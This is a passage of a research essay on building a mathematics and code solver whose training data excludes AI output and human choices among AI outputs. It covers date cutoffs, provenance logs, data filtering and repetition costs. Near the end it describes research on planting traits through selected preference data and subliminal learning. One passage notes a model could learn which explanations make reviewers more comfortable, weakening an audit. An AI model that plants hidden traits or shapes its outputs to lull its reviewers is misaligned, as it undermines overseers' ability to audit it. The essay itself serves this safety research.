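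Logs also omit the outputs of other companies' models. Suppose the developer's solver produced 30% of the AI-written proofs in a library, and matching finds 80% of those. Matching then finds only 24% of all the AI-written proofs (0.30 × 0.80). If AI-written proofs make up 22% of the library, filtering reduces their share to about 18%. Companies could search one another's logs on request, but this would not cover models that people run on their own computers, and customers may object to companies keeping their outputs at all.

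Matching is still more useful than its 24% sensitivity suggests, because the proofs it finds are the solver's own adopted outputs, which matter most for the audit. The log also contains the three proofs the mathematician deleted, which are not in any public source. By comparing the adopted and deleted proofs, the developer could measure which features people select for and check whether a filter leaves too many of them in the data. This comparison is a record of human preferences, so it must stay out of the solver's training data.

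### A counterexample and its explanation

Even a perfect record would leave the developer to decide what counts as AI-assisted. Two mathematical results from 2026 show why this is hard.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn n complex numbers into n others through polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, so no two points can land in the same place. Monash Lens reported in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X in July 2026 that the conjecture is false and that he had used the company's model Fable 5 to find a counterexample. The counterexample is a three-dimensional map whose determinant is −2 everywhere, but three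 different points land on (−1/4, 0, 0).

These facts are quick to check but don't explain why such a map exists. A day after the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao published an explanation, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It starts by multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could serve as L, so three different pairs give the same product. Tao then requires L and Q to have no root in common and fixes their relative scale. Any small change to the pair now changes the product, so the map from pairs to products is one-to-one at close range but three-to-one overall. Tao gets the counterexample by restricting this map to a three-dimensional slice that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space.

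Tao adapted an existing geometric explanation, aiming to use little algebraic geometry and as few "miracles" as possible. In the post, he explains why he prefers the language of analysis and admits that one step still lacks a fully satisfying geometric reason. The post therefore contains a lot of information about what an expert reader wants from a proof.

At the end of the post, Tao discloses using a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some calculations. A filter that looked for such disclosures would remove the post. If Tao had worked without the chatbot, the filter would have kept the same explanation, even though the explanation exists only because mathematicians thought an AI's result was worth understanding.

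A model learns little from that choice of subject alone, because the conjecture was famous long before 2022 and any refutation would have attracted attention. A solver would learn more from how people respond to a correct answer they don't understand. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen start from the complaint that AIs don't explain their answers, then show why the formula contains its particular combinations of variables. A model trained on such papers could learn which kinds of explanation make reviewers more comfortable with its results, and that knowledge would weaken the audit.

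### Re-proofs of faster matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes roughly n^ω arithmetic operations, where ω is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. Decades of research had lowered the best upper bound on ω to about 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof on 6 October 2026 that ω is at most 9/4, and a proof in late November that ω is exactly 9/4.

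The October proof covered only matrices of complex numbers, and it showed that fast algorithms exist but didn't construct one. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) report in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that by the next day, other researchers had extended the result to every field (a number system in which you can add, subtract, multiply and divide) in three separate Lean proofs. They wrote one of the three themselves. Their paper also covers rectangular matrices and proves that no combination of the October proof's basic ingredients can give a better bound.

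*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives another. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) replaces some of the original proof's abstract machinery with a more traditional tool. It lists seven other works that had simplified or extended the proof by 9 November.

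Three of these papers include detailed statements about AI use.

| Paper | What it adds | Declared use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doğan and colleagues | A simpler proof for every field | Understanding OpenAI's proof, proofreading |
| Amanov and colleagues | Rectangular matrices and a limit on the method | Understanding the proof, finding proofs of the more general results |
| Pass | An explicit algorithm | Exploring constructions, writing and revising most of the text, producing the Lean version |

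A single label for AI assistance would hide whether the AI contributed ideas or text. Pass reports coming up with the main ideas and using an AI to write most of the text. Amanov and colleagues used AI to find some of the mathematics but made the writing choices themselves. A filter for AI-written text should remove Pass's paper and keep theirs, while a filter for AI-generated ideas might do the reverse. A filter based on what a paper builds on would remove both, because each starts from OpenAI's proof.

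The rewriting may matter more to a solver's developer than the text or the ideas, because the original and its re-proofs together serve as before-and-after examples. Doğan and colleagues removed abstract objects called spectral points, and Pass replaced an existence argument with a recipe. Pass's Lean version has about 3,600 lines and OpenAI's has 20,700, although the longer one also includes general-purpose tools. Several pages of rewriting can reveal far more about the writer's taste than a choice among four proofs, because they also show what the writer thinks a better proof looks like.

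But the re-proofs also contain mathematics that the original lacks. A solver trained without them would miss the extension to every field, the explicit algorithms and the limit on the method.

### How far descent reaches

Excluding everything that builds on an AI result would soon remove most of an active field. Suppose that 2% of current results come from AI, that each new paper depends on five results from the previous generation of papers, and that nobody uses AI again. The probability that none of a new paper's five results came from AI is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so the rule excludes about 10% of the first new generation, 40% of the second and 92% of the third.

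The excluded share would grow more slowly than in the model, since papers also rely on old results. If each of the five results a paper relies on has an even chance of coming from before the use of AI, the rule excludes 5%, 12% and 26% of the first three generations. The share still grows with each generation even if no new AI results are added, and real papers will keep adding them.

AI results can also descend from human work. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) traces one of the main steps in OpenAI's proof to established human methods, including Volker Strassen's technique of degeneration. Doğan and colleagues then applied their version of this step to an object that Strassen studied in 1987 and obtained a bound of 2.3212, already better than the pre-2026 record. That bound combines a human object, an AI's argument and a human rewriting of the argument, so a record of its ancestry would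 list both humans and AI however the developer separated human work from AI work.

A less drastic rule would keep the results and remove the explanations. For the Jacobian conjecture, the developer could include the formula, the determinant and the three points but leave out Tao's post. For matrix multiplication, the developer could include the formal theorem and let an automated system find its own proof. This rule would remove most of what the re-proofs reveal about taste, but the data would still show which theorems people found worth stating. The developer would also lose the ideas that make a result useful for proving others, which are often in the explanation.

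### AI vocabulary in human speech

People also pick up AI style without working on an AI result. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studied transcripts of hundreds of thousands of academic talks on YouTube. Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became noticeably more common in the talks after ChatGPT's release.

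Some speakers may have read from scripts that an AI helped write, so some of this increase may not reflect a change in how people talk. Written text is harder to study, because a researcher who sees "delve" in a new paper can't easily tell whether the author picked up the word or an AI supplied it. The vocabulary of research papers was also changing before chatbots existed, as the false alarms on abstracts from 2020 show.

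If a mathematician reads hundreds of AI-written proofs and starts to name and arrange lemmas in the same way, no watermark, trailer or log entry will record that influence. An accurate provenance record would classify the mathematician's next proof as purely human, even though the proof would reflect which of the AI's habits the mathematician had adopted.

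## Date cutoffs: how clean they are and what they cost

To apply a date cutoff, a developer only has to know that an item existed before the cutoff date. The developer doesn't need a detector or a watermark key, and doesn't have to rely on contributors being honest. Landymore, in *ChatGPT Has Already Polluted the Internet So Badly*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, one of Burden's coauthors, calling everything before 2022 "safe, fine, clean" and everything after it "dirty".

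Measurements mostly support treating prose from before 2022 as free of AI output. Pangram 4 flagged almost no web pages from those years, and Huang and colleagues' detector flagged almost no mathematical passages.

The software engineer John Graham-Cumming runs an online catalogue, named after low-background steel, of data from before AI text became common. According to SaskToday, it lists a complete copy of Wikipedia from August 2022. That copy is too late for a cutoff at the start of 2022 but early enough for one at OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on November 30, which The Register (2025) compares to the first atomic explosion. Choosing the later cutoff gives a developer up to 11 months more data but lets in a few more early AI texts.

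Burden and colleagues worry that old data will favour established companies, since the operators of email services and grammar checkers hold huge private collections that newcomers can't get. They suggest that a trusted body could hold such datasets and charge for access. The established companies' advantage matters less for a domain-restricted solver, because old mathematics papers and open-source code are already public.

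### Software from before the line

AI writing tools didn't all arrive in 2022, and code assistants came earlier than chatbots.

| Tool | When people could use it | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer, part of Isabelle | Late 2000s | Short formal proofs |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Prose |
| Tabnine's neural version | July 2019 | Code completions |
| GPT-3 | June 2020, by invitation | Prose and some code |
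| GitHub Copilot | June 2021 as a preview, June 2022 for everyone | Code |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Prose and code |

Programmers press a key to keep a Copilot suggestion, and each one they keep is an adopted output, so code needs a cutoff no later than June 2021. A strict developer would choose July 2019. Moving the cutoff from January 2022 to June 2021 excludes about seven more months of code, which is little compared with the nearly five years that the January 2022 cutoff already excludes.

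Nobody seems to have measured how much AI-generated code dates from the second half of 2021. Xu and colleagues' detector flagged fewer than 1% of files from repositories created before 2022, but they counted every flag as a mistake, so their test can't show whether some of the flagged files came from Copilot.

People chose among the outputs of other software long before they used language models. Chess players have prepared with engines since the 1990s. They pick a move they feel comfortable playing from several that the engine rates about equally, so a database of games from 2015 records many choices among machine outputs. Similarly, Sledgehammer sends a goal to several automatic provers, and the user inserts one of the short proofs they return. Many formal proofs from 2015 are therefore adopted outputs in the full sense.

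No practical date cutoff excludes all choices among automated provers' outputs. Lean's Mathlib began only in 2017, so a cutoff early enough to exclude automated provers would also exclude the whole library. But choices among Sledgehammer's proofs are probably less informative than choices among a language model's, because Sledgehammer's proofs are usually a line or two long, with no comments and few names, and so give people little to judge by taste.

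### When the date is wrong

Dating a new file too early is worse than dating an old file too late, because it lets AI output into the training data, whereas the other mistake only excludes some clean data.

Web pages dated before a cutoff often contain later information, which is the more harmful error. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues searched Google for material on 393 forecasting questions, limiting the results to pages from before a given date. They used a language model to check 38,879 pages and found later information on a third of them. The share was over 46% for cutoffs in 2021 and 2022, probably because those pages had had longer to change. Results from DuckDuckGo were about as bad.

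Some of these pages had been updated since they were first published. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. Another page carried an unchanged article from 2016, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. One page gave 2020 as its last update, yet its text described Finland joining NATO in 2023, so checking the page's own date wouldn't have revealed the later text.

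If the pages with later information contained AI text as often as English web pages in general (32.8%), a search filter set to 2021 or 2022 would leave an AI share of about 15%. The free Pangram model left an estimated 12.5% without using dates. The 15% is probably too high for a solver's data, since pages about current events change more than lecture notes do, and a page can have a new headline in its sidebar without containing any AI text. Still, relying on a search engine's dates gives a developer much less protection than the phrase "pre-2022 data" suggests.

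Checking each page for facts from after the cutoff works better. *OracleProto* (2026), a system for testing AI forecasters, filters search results by content as well as date. Of 10,000 results that passed, 137 (1.37%) still stated such a fact. This method depends on datable facts. A news story from 2024 usually mentions something that happened in 2024, but a proof of a lemma about finite groups may contain nothing that shows when it was written.

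Search engine rankings also bring in later judgements. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that an engine ranks old pages with methods and knowledge from after the cutoff. Similarly, if a developer selects code repositories from 2018 by their popularity in 2026, the selection reflects what people liked in 2026, even if every file dates from 2018.

For code, the obvious date to filter by is the one that Git, the standard version-control program, stores with each commit. Git takes it from the contributor's computer, but the contributor can set it to anything, and people can rewrite commits later. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025), in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, compared successive copies of 111 million repositories and found rewritten histories in 1.22 million (1.1%). Of the 1.16 million commits in which people had directly changed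 only the metadata, about 769,000 had a different date.

Most of these changes are probably harmless to a cutoff. A common reason for rewriting is to rebase, which means reapplying a series of changes on top of newer work. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) explains that this replaces the original times with later ones. Old code can then look new, so the cutoff excludes it and the developer can't train on it. More than 1.22 million repositories have probably been rewritten, because Rapaport and colleagues had to leave out 199 million repositories and packages with fewer than two archived copies to compare.

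A date cutoff for code can tolerate quite a few errors. If 5% of the files dated before the cutoff are really newer, and half of those involve AI, the AI share is 2.5%. At that share, one round of retraining in the earlier example with two kinds of proof would raise the textbook share from 0.500 to 0.503, compared with 0.540 after filtering with Xu and colleagues' detector.

### Measuring a model's effective cutoff

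AI companies usually state the date at which a model's training data ends. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) checked these dates against what the models had learned. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on each month's versions. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, since those are the versions it predicts best.

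Models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, passed the test because their perplexity was lowest for March 2020, the date of the dataset's Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama models were trained on a copy from March 2023, but their perplexity was lowest for mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions before 2023. Most of it came from web crawls, which contain many old copies of pages.

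Wrongly discarding older human text is the less harmful kind of error for a date cutoff. A crawl from 2023 contains plenty of human text from 2019, and a developer who discards the crawl loses whatever part of that text earlier crawls missed.

Cheng and colleagues' results for another model, FalconRW, are more worrying. Its developers had excluded every page on Wikipedia's own site, but the model's perplexity was still lowest on versions of Wikipedia articles from around January 2020, because other websites had copied them. Programmers also copy code freely, so an AI developer could exclude a library's recent versions and still download them from somebody else's repository under an older date.

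A solver's developer could run the same test on monthly versions of Mathlib. Perplexity should be lowest on a version from before the cutoff. If it is lowest on a later version, something has gone wrong. But passing the test proves little, because the test shows where most of the data lies and can miss small amounts of later material.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. The model predicts descriptions of events after 1930 less well than descriptions of earlier ones, as it should, but it also learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Levine and colleagues had used a program to remove documents with anachronisms from the corpus, but some later text still got through. They say this can happen when library records give the wrong date or when a later editor adds an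 introduction or footnotes to an old book.

Explaining an odd result requires access to the training data. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) quotes Marone saying that the team could analyse closed models with the same method but couldn't verify the findings. A developer who builds a solver on another company's closed model would have the same problem.

### Dates that can be trusted

The best evidence that a file existed in 2021 is a copy that somebody else stored that year. For code, the main source of such copies is Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that regularly visits public repositories and saves their full history. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026) explains that when a project rewrites its history, the archive adds a new snapshot and leaves the earlier ones untouched.

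The archive identifies each file by a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's content. Changing one character changes the hash. A commit's identifier also depends on the identifiers of the commits before it, so changing an old commit changes every identifier that follows.

A developer could use these identifiers instead of dates by computing the hash of each file in a new download and looking for it in snapshots from before the cutoff. A match shows that the file existed before the cutoff, whatever date its current repository gives. *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026) notes that identical files share a single entry across all projects, so this check also recovers old files that people have copied into new repositories. It rejects an old file if someone has since changed even a single space, but that error only reduces the amount of data.

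Archives of other material allow similar checks. The Internet Archive has saved more than a trillion dated copies of web pages, according to Lab News' *Lab Babble*. ArXiv keeps each version of a paper with its submission date, so a developer can take the last version from before 2022. El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen, time-stamped snapshots of the web for the same reason, though they didn't test any.

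A cryptographic timestamp gives the same assurance without a public copy of the file. The owner sends a hash of the file to a timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the result. Anyone with the file can later recompute the hash and check the signature, which proves that the file existed by that time. Nobody can now obtain an honest timestamp for 2021, so timestamps can protect old collections only if the owners stamped them at the time. They could be more useful to a company that wants to record the present state of its data for a future cutoff.

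### What the cutoff leaves out

*Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment* (2024) reports that Software Heritage, an archive of public code, held more than 17 billion distinct source files. *Art in Humanity's Code* (2026) puts the total at almost 30 billion by May 2026. About 43% of the files therefore reached the archive in the roughly two years between these counts. A developer who accepts only snapshots from before 2022 would lose all of these, plus whatever arrived between 2022 and 2024. The archive also keeps finding older code, so the share of the lost files written after 2021 is unknown.

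A search found no published figure for how much of Mathlib or of arXiv's mathematics dates from after 2021, though it could have missed one. Jin and colleagues' count for 2026 works out to about 70,000 mathematics submissions a year, which gives some idea of the scale.

For Mathlib, the bigger problem is that its language has changed. At the start of 2022 the library was written in Lean 3, and its contributors finished moving it to Lean 4, which is incompatible, in July 2023. A solver trained on the older library would write proofs that the current checker rejects. The developer could run the old files through an automatic translator and let the solver repair the failures, using only the checker to test the repairs. That would avoid the many small choices people made when they did this work by hand.

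The frozen solver would also lack several important results. Its training data would include the proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most about 2.373, but not the November 2026 proof that it is exactly 9/4. It would treat the Jacobian conjecture as open. It would also miss work that people did themselves, such as the 2023 proof by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a central problem about sets with a lot of additive structure.

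A solver can use a result it never saw in training if the developer adds the formal statement to its library. People still choose which statements to add, but a short list of theorems reflects far less human taste than thousands of pages of exposition. However, adding statements doesn't give the solver practice with the methods behind the new results.

### Older data and repeated data

The age of training data has a small but lasting effect on ordinary language tasks. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports an experiment with four models of 1.5 billion parameters, trained on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. Each model was then trained further on dated examples from five tasks involving news, Twitter and science. For every year between the original training data and the test, performance fell by an average of 0.41 points overall and 0.23 points on the science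 task. Further training on recent examples didn't remove the loss.

If the loss grows steadily, a five-year gap lowers scores by about 2 points on average and by a little over 1 on the science task. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) found a roughly linear loss, but with the age of the data used in further training. Larger models might lose more, since a model with only 20 million parameters showed almost no effect.

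These tasks reflect changes in vocabulary and in what people write about. Performance should drop less in mathematics, because a correct proof from 2015 is still correct. It probably drops more in programming, because a call to a library function can stop working when the library changes.

A smaller corpus also means that the developer must train on the same text several times. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much this costs. They defined the value of a repeated token as

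η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

where U is the number of unique tokens, D is the total number of training tokens including repeats, and U_eq is the amount of fresh data that would give the same result in a single pass. Suppose that a model sees 6 billion tokens twice and ends up as good as a model that saw 11.4 billion fresh tokens once. Then η = (11.4 − 6)/(12 − 6) = 0.9, so each repeated token was worth 90% of a fresh one.

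In their main experiments, η for a second pass was between 0.87 and 1.02. If a cutoff removes half of a corpus, training twice on the rest therefore recovers between 94% and 101% of the value of the full amount. More passes bring less. Repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where N is the number of parameters. That is about 5 passes with 20 training tokens per parameter and about 10 with 300.

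Chai and Xiong also give a formula for the harm done by replacing fresh data with repeats:

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, with z = (R − 1) × N/U

Here R is the number of passes, and N includes every parameter. For a model with 300 million parameters and 12 billion training tokens, removing half of the data means making two passes over 6 billion unique tokens. This gives z = 0.05 and an extra loss of 0.0008, too small for the experiments to detect. Removing 90% means making ten passes over 1.2 billion tokens, which gives z = 2.25 and an extra loss of 0.048, nearly 60 times as much.

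A large solver would probably tolerate less repetition. With a fixed corpus, Chai and Xiong found that the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one, and current models are far larger. Results also worsened faster with repetition when the text was more predictable. Code and formal proofs tend to be predictable, so averages for web text may understate the harm from repeating them.

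*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites an earlier finding that repeating data stops helping at about 40 passes. Changes to the training method can reduce the harm from having less data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that strong weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small, cut overfitting by about 70%. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also trained their models to predict text with random parts of the input hidden. They estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique data, which would make up for losing 23% of a corpus.

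### Models trained only on old text

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried a much earlier cutoff in *A Language Model from 1913*, training a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. It answered 43.3% of questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a school science test. Talkie scored 55.8%, and Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 77.4%.

The date explains only part of this gap. Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin of talkie with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on average, but the difference shrank by about half when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models were similar at basic language and arithmetic tasks. Poor scans also hurt the old-text models. In a separate test, models trained on machine-read pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions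 of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. A 2022 cutoff avoids the scanning problem, since most of the text was digital from the start.

Subjects missing from the training data are harder to make up for. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of Python programs and asked for new ones. The models solved some problems, but every correct answer was a single line or a small change to an example. Training data that stops at 2022 would include plenty of Python, so a solver trained on it would have this difficulty only with newer languages and tools.

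Training a model only on a period's texts doesn't guarantee that it knows the period well. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, while the modern Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Talkie did better at sounding like the right period. The models differ in many ways besides the date of their data, so the scores don't show how much of the difference is due to the cutoff.

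These projects also show how modern preferences can return after the original training. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers while teaching it to follow instructions. After this stage, an earlier, smaller version produced listicles, the numbered lists common on the modern web. Luo and colleagues were stricter and built every response from words in a pre-1913 source, apart from a short list of common function words. But they had Claude Opus write the questions for their first set of examples, and a language model picked the best responses. A solver's developer would also have to exclude AI judges, because their makers trained them on human ratings.

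### Replacing the lost data

Problems that a program generates and checks by itself are the cleanest substitute. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry (2024) on about 100 million synthetic examples. A program drew random figures, deduced facts about them, and worked backwards to find a proof of each fact, so no person chose the individual theorems.

Human choices get back into the data if people keep only the theorems they find interesting, or adjust the generator until its problems look like competition problems. Adjusting the generator reveals less, because picking one of 100 settings adds at most 6.6 bits of information (log₂ 100) to the whole dataset, while picking one proof out of four can add 2 bits every time. Most random theorems are dull, so developers will be tempted to filter them by taste.

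Self-play is similar. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 from the rules and games against itself, without the engine-assisted human games found in databases. In mathematics, one copy of a solver could propose problems and another could try to solve them, with a proof checker verifying the proofs. People don't influence which proofs survive unless the developers reward elegance or keep the version of the solver whose proofs they like best. People still supply the solver's starting definitions, though, and the system may drift toward problems that are hard for it but useless.

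Raw measurements from telescopes, DNA sequencers and other instruments contain no AI writing, whatever their date. A solver for physics or biology could use them, but one for pure mathematics would gain little. Human choices among AI outputs can still influence what gets measured. If an AI proposes four experiments and a laboratory runs one, the resulting data depends on that choice, even though a machine recorded every number. Surveys that follow a schedule fixed in advance, such as a telescope scan of the whole sky, avoid most of this problem.

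Newly commissioned human work is the riskiest substitute, because it is hard to know whether people did it themselves. *The Low-Background Steel of AI* (Rickard, 2023) noted that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, were already using language models to do their work. A developer could pay mathematicians to write proofs on supervised computers with no internet connection, but this would be slow and expensive. The mathematicians would also have spent years reading AI-written proofs and might have absorbed some of their habits. The developer would still have to decide which submissions to accept, though accepting everything that passes the proof checker would at least keep the developer's own taste out of the data.

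## What the remaining data still teaches about people

A perfect filter would leave a domain-restricted solver with only mathematics and code that people had written without AI. The solver would never see which AI outputs people chose to use, but it would still learn about people, because people decided what to write down and how.

### Human choices in old mathematics and code

A proof checker accepts any true statement with a valid proof, and most true statements, such as 4,817 + 2,206 = 7,023, are uninteresting. But a library of human mathematics contains mostly theorems that somebody thought worth proving, so a model that learns to predict the library also learns something about what mathematicians find interesting.

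A model can also learn about people from how they write mathematics. Base ten probably comes from counting on fingers. Mathematicians divide long arguments into lemmas short enough for a reader to follow, which reflects how much a person can keep in mind at once. They write "clearly" where they expect readers to agree and add detail where they expect readers to get lost.

Code reveals more about people, since most programs serve them. Programmers give variables names like "days_overdue" and "spouse_income", though a program would run just as well with x1 and x2. From payroll software, a model could learn that people work about five days in seven, get sick and marry. It could learn from a login page that they forget passwords, and from a box asking them to confirm a deletion that they click without thinking. The statistics language R comes with practice datasets on who survived the sinking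 of the Titanic and on the attitudes of office workers at a financial company. The most revealing programs predict which video or advertisement a person will click on, because they already contain a crude model of people.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even tasks that seem independent of people "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". Their example, a city's transit system, is hard to specify without describing the passengers. Abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them, particularly if the designer adapted them from a more human problem. They expect an AI trained in a program-generated virtual environment to learn much less about people than one trained on human text and video.

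An item of old data may contain more information about taste than an adopted output does. A choice among four proofs provides at most 2 bits. If someone writes a 40-token proof by hand and one token in four is a free choice between two equally valid options, the proof records 10 bits. But these choices show how people write when nobody offers them alternatives, so they are only indirect evidence of what people would accept from an AI, which matters more for the audit.

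### Facts pieced together from hints

A developer could also remove the most obviously human material from the old data, such as comments, practice datasets and advertising software. How much this helps depends on whether a model can reconstruct a missing subject from what remains.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes five tests of this ability. In one, researchers fine-tuned a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model inferred that the city was Paris and used this to answer further questions, without writing out any reasoning first. The ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complex structures.

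*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related test with fictitious chatbots. After training on facts about each chatbot and then on examples of one chatbot's behaviour, GPT-4o could sometimes infer which chatbot had produced the examples. It failed for some behaviours, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the ability. A solver might make a similar inference if its data included both a library's style guide and the proofs that followed it, so leaving out the style guide is an easy precaution.

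These models had a large advantage over a solver with no knowledge of people. They were trained on much of the public web, including text about Paris and chatbots, so they only had to match the clues to something familiar. The solver would have to come up with the idea of a reader with limited memory and patience from little more than the sizes of lemmas, and neither study tested anything that hard.

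A model can learn a surprising amount about a subject from small remnants of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from occasional French sentences in its English training documents. Technical data contains similar fragments about people, such as a joke in a comment, a dedication, or a word problem about two friends sharing a cake.

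### How well removal has worked

Researchers have tested removal most thoroughly on dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. For one, they used a keyword list to remove about 8% of the documents, to keep out biology that might help someone build a weapon. When that model had to rate each possible answer separately on questions about that biology, it scored about as well as random guessing, with no noticeable loss of general ability. It also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

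Rathi and Radford removed medicine instead and tried to keep the rest of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to compare deleting whole documents with hiding only the medical tokens within them. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered data needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the token-filtered model's medical predictions, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model's. A solver's developer could use token filtering to hide passages about people in old technical data without losing the mathematics around them.

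Both groups removed a subject with its own vocabulary. Taste in proofs is harder to filter because it has no such vocabulary and every proof shows some of it, so a developer could remove it all only by removing the whole library. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well against precise facts that come from a small share of the documents. It seems to work less well against propensities, such as writing toxic text, which a model can have without any precise knowledge. A preference for textbook-like proofs is closer to a propensity than to a precise fact.

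The models most like a domain-restricted solver are in biology. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences alone, with and without viral proteins. They scored how well each model ranked mutations by their effects, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an uninformative one. In the largest models (3 billion parameters), removing all viral proteins lowered the average score on viral mutations by 0.124 and left the score on other mutations almost unchanged.

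Most of the loss came from the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The unfiltered models had predicted that family best. Removing more data had diminishing returns. In models with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter excluded 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but raised the error on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much.

Further training restored the lost ability. Even the largest filtered model caught up with the unfiltered version after less than $80 of training on viral proteins. This took less than 1.4 billion tokens, under half a percent of the model's original training data. Data that the filter allowed also helped. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score.

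This suggests that a solver's ignorance can be real but short-lived. A developer who filters the original training data could undo much of the effect by later fine-tuning the solver, even briefly, on proofs that users liked. The comparison is imperfect because viral proteins come in labelled families that a developer can set aside, while human taste has no such labelled groups.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

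A filter by subject also assumes that information about a subject appears only in data about that subject. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, describes an extreme exception. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on these numbers acquired the same trait. The researchers call this subliminal learning.

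Human writing shouldn't pass traits to a solver the way a teacher model's numbers can pass them to a student model. Anthropic reported in a 2025 post that this effect was unreliable when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers contained patterns specific to one model. A person who prefers short proofs has no base model in common with the solver. The effect is also less alarming because the traits were simple, as Nature Asia notes in its summary of the work.

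The effect also depends on the details of training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they fine-tuned a small set of added parameters, not the whole model. It also usually disappeared if the instructions at the start of a conversation differed between training and testing. Later experiments did produce it in whole models, but this was harder and took up to a million training examples and carefully chosen settings.

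Selection can plant traits too, even when every item comes from an existing dataset. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started with ordinary preference data, in which each entry has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. They wrote an instruction s for the trait they wanted, such as "respond in Spanish", and gave each response r to a prompt p the score

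Δ = log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p)

The score is positive if the instruction makes the response more likely. The researchers then kept the entries in which the preferred response scored furthest above the rejected one. A model trained on those entries answered in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish.

This happens because many tiny effects add up. Suppose each training example pushes the model one unit in a mostly random direction, including 0.01 units toward Spanish. After n examples, the pushes toward Spanish total 0.01 × n, while the random parts mostly cancel, leaving about √n. The two totals are equal at 10,000 examples, and at a million the total push toward Spanish is ten times as large as the random part.

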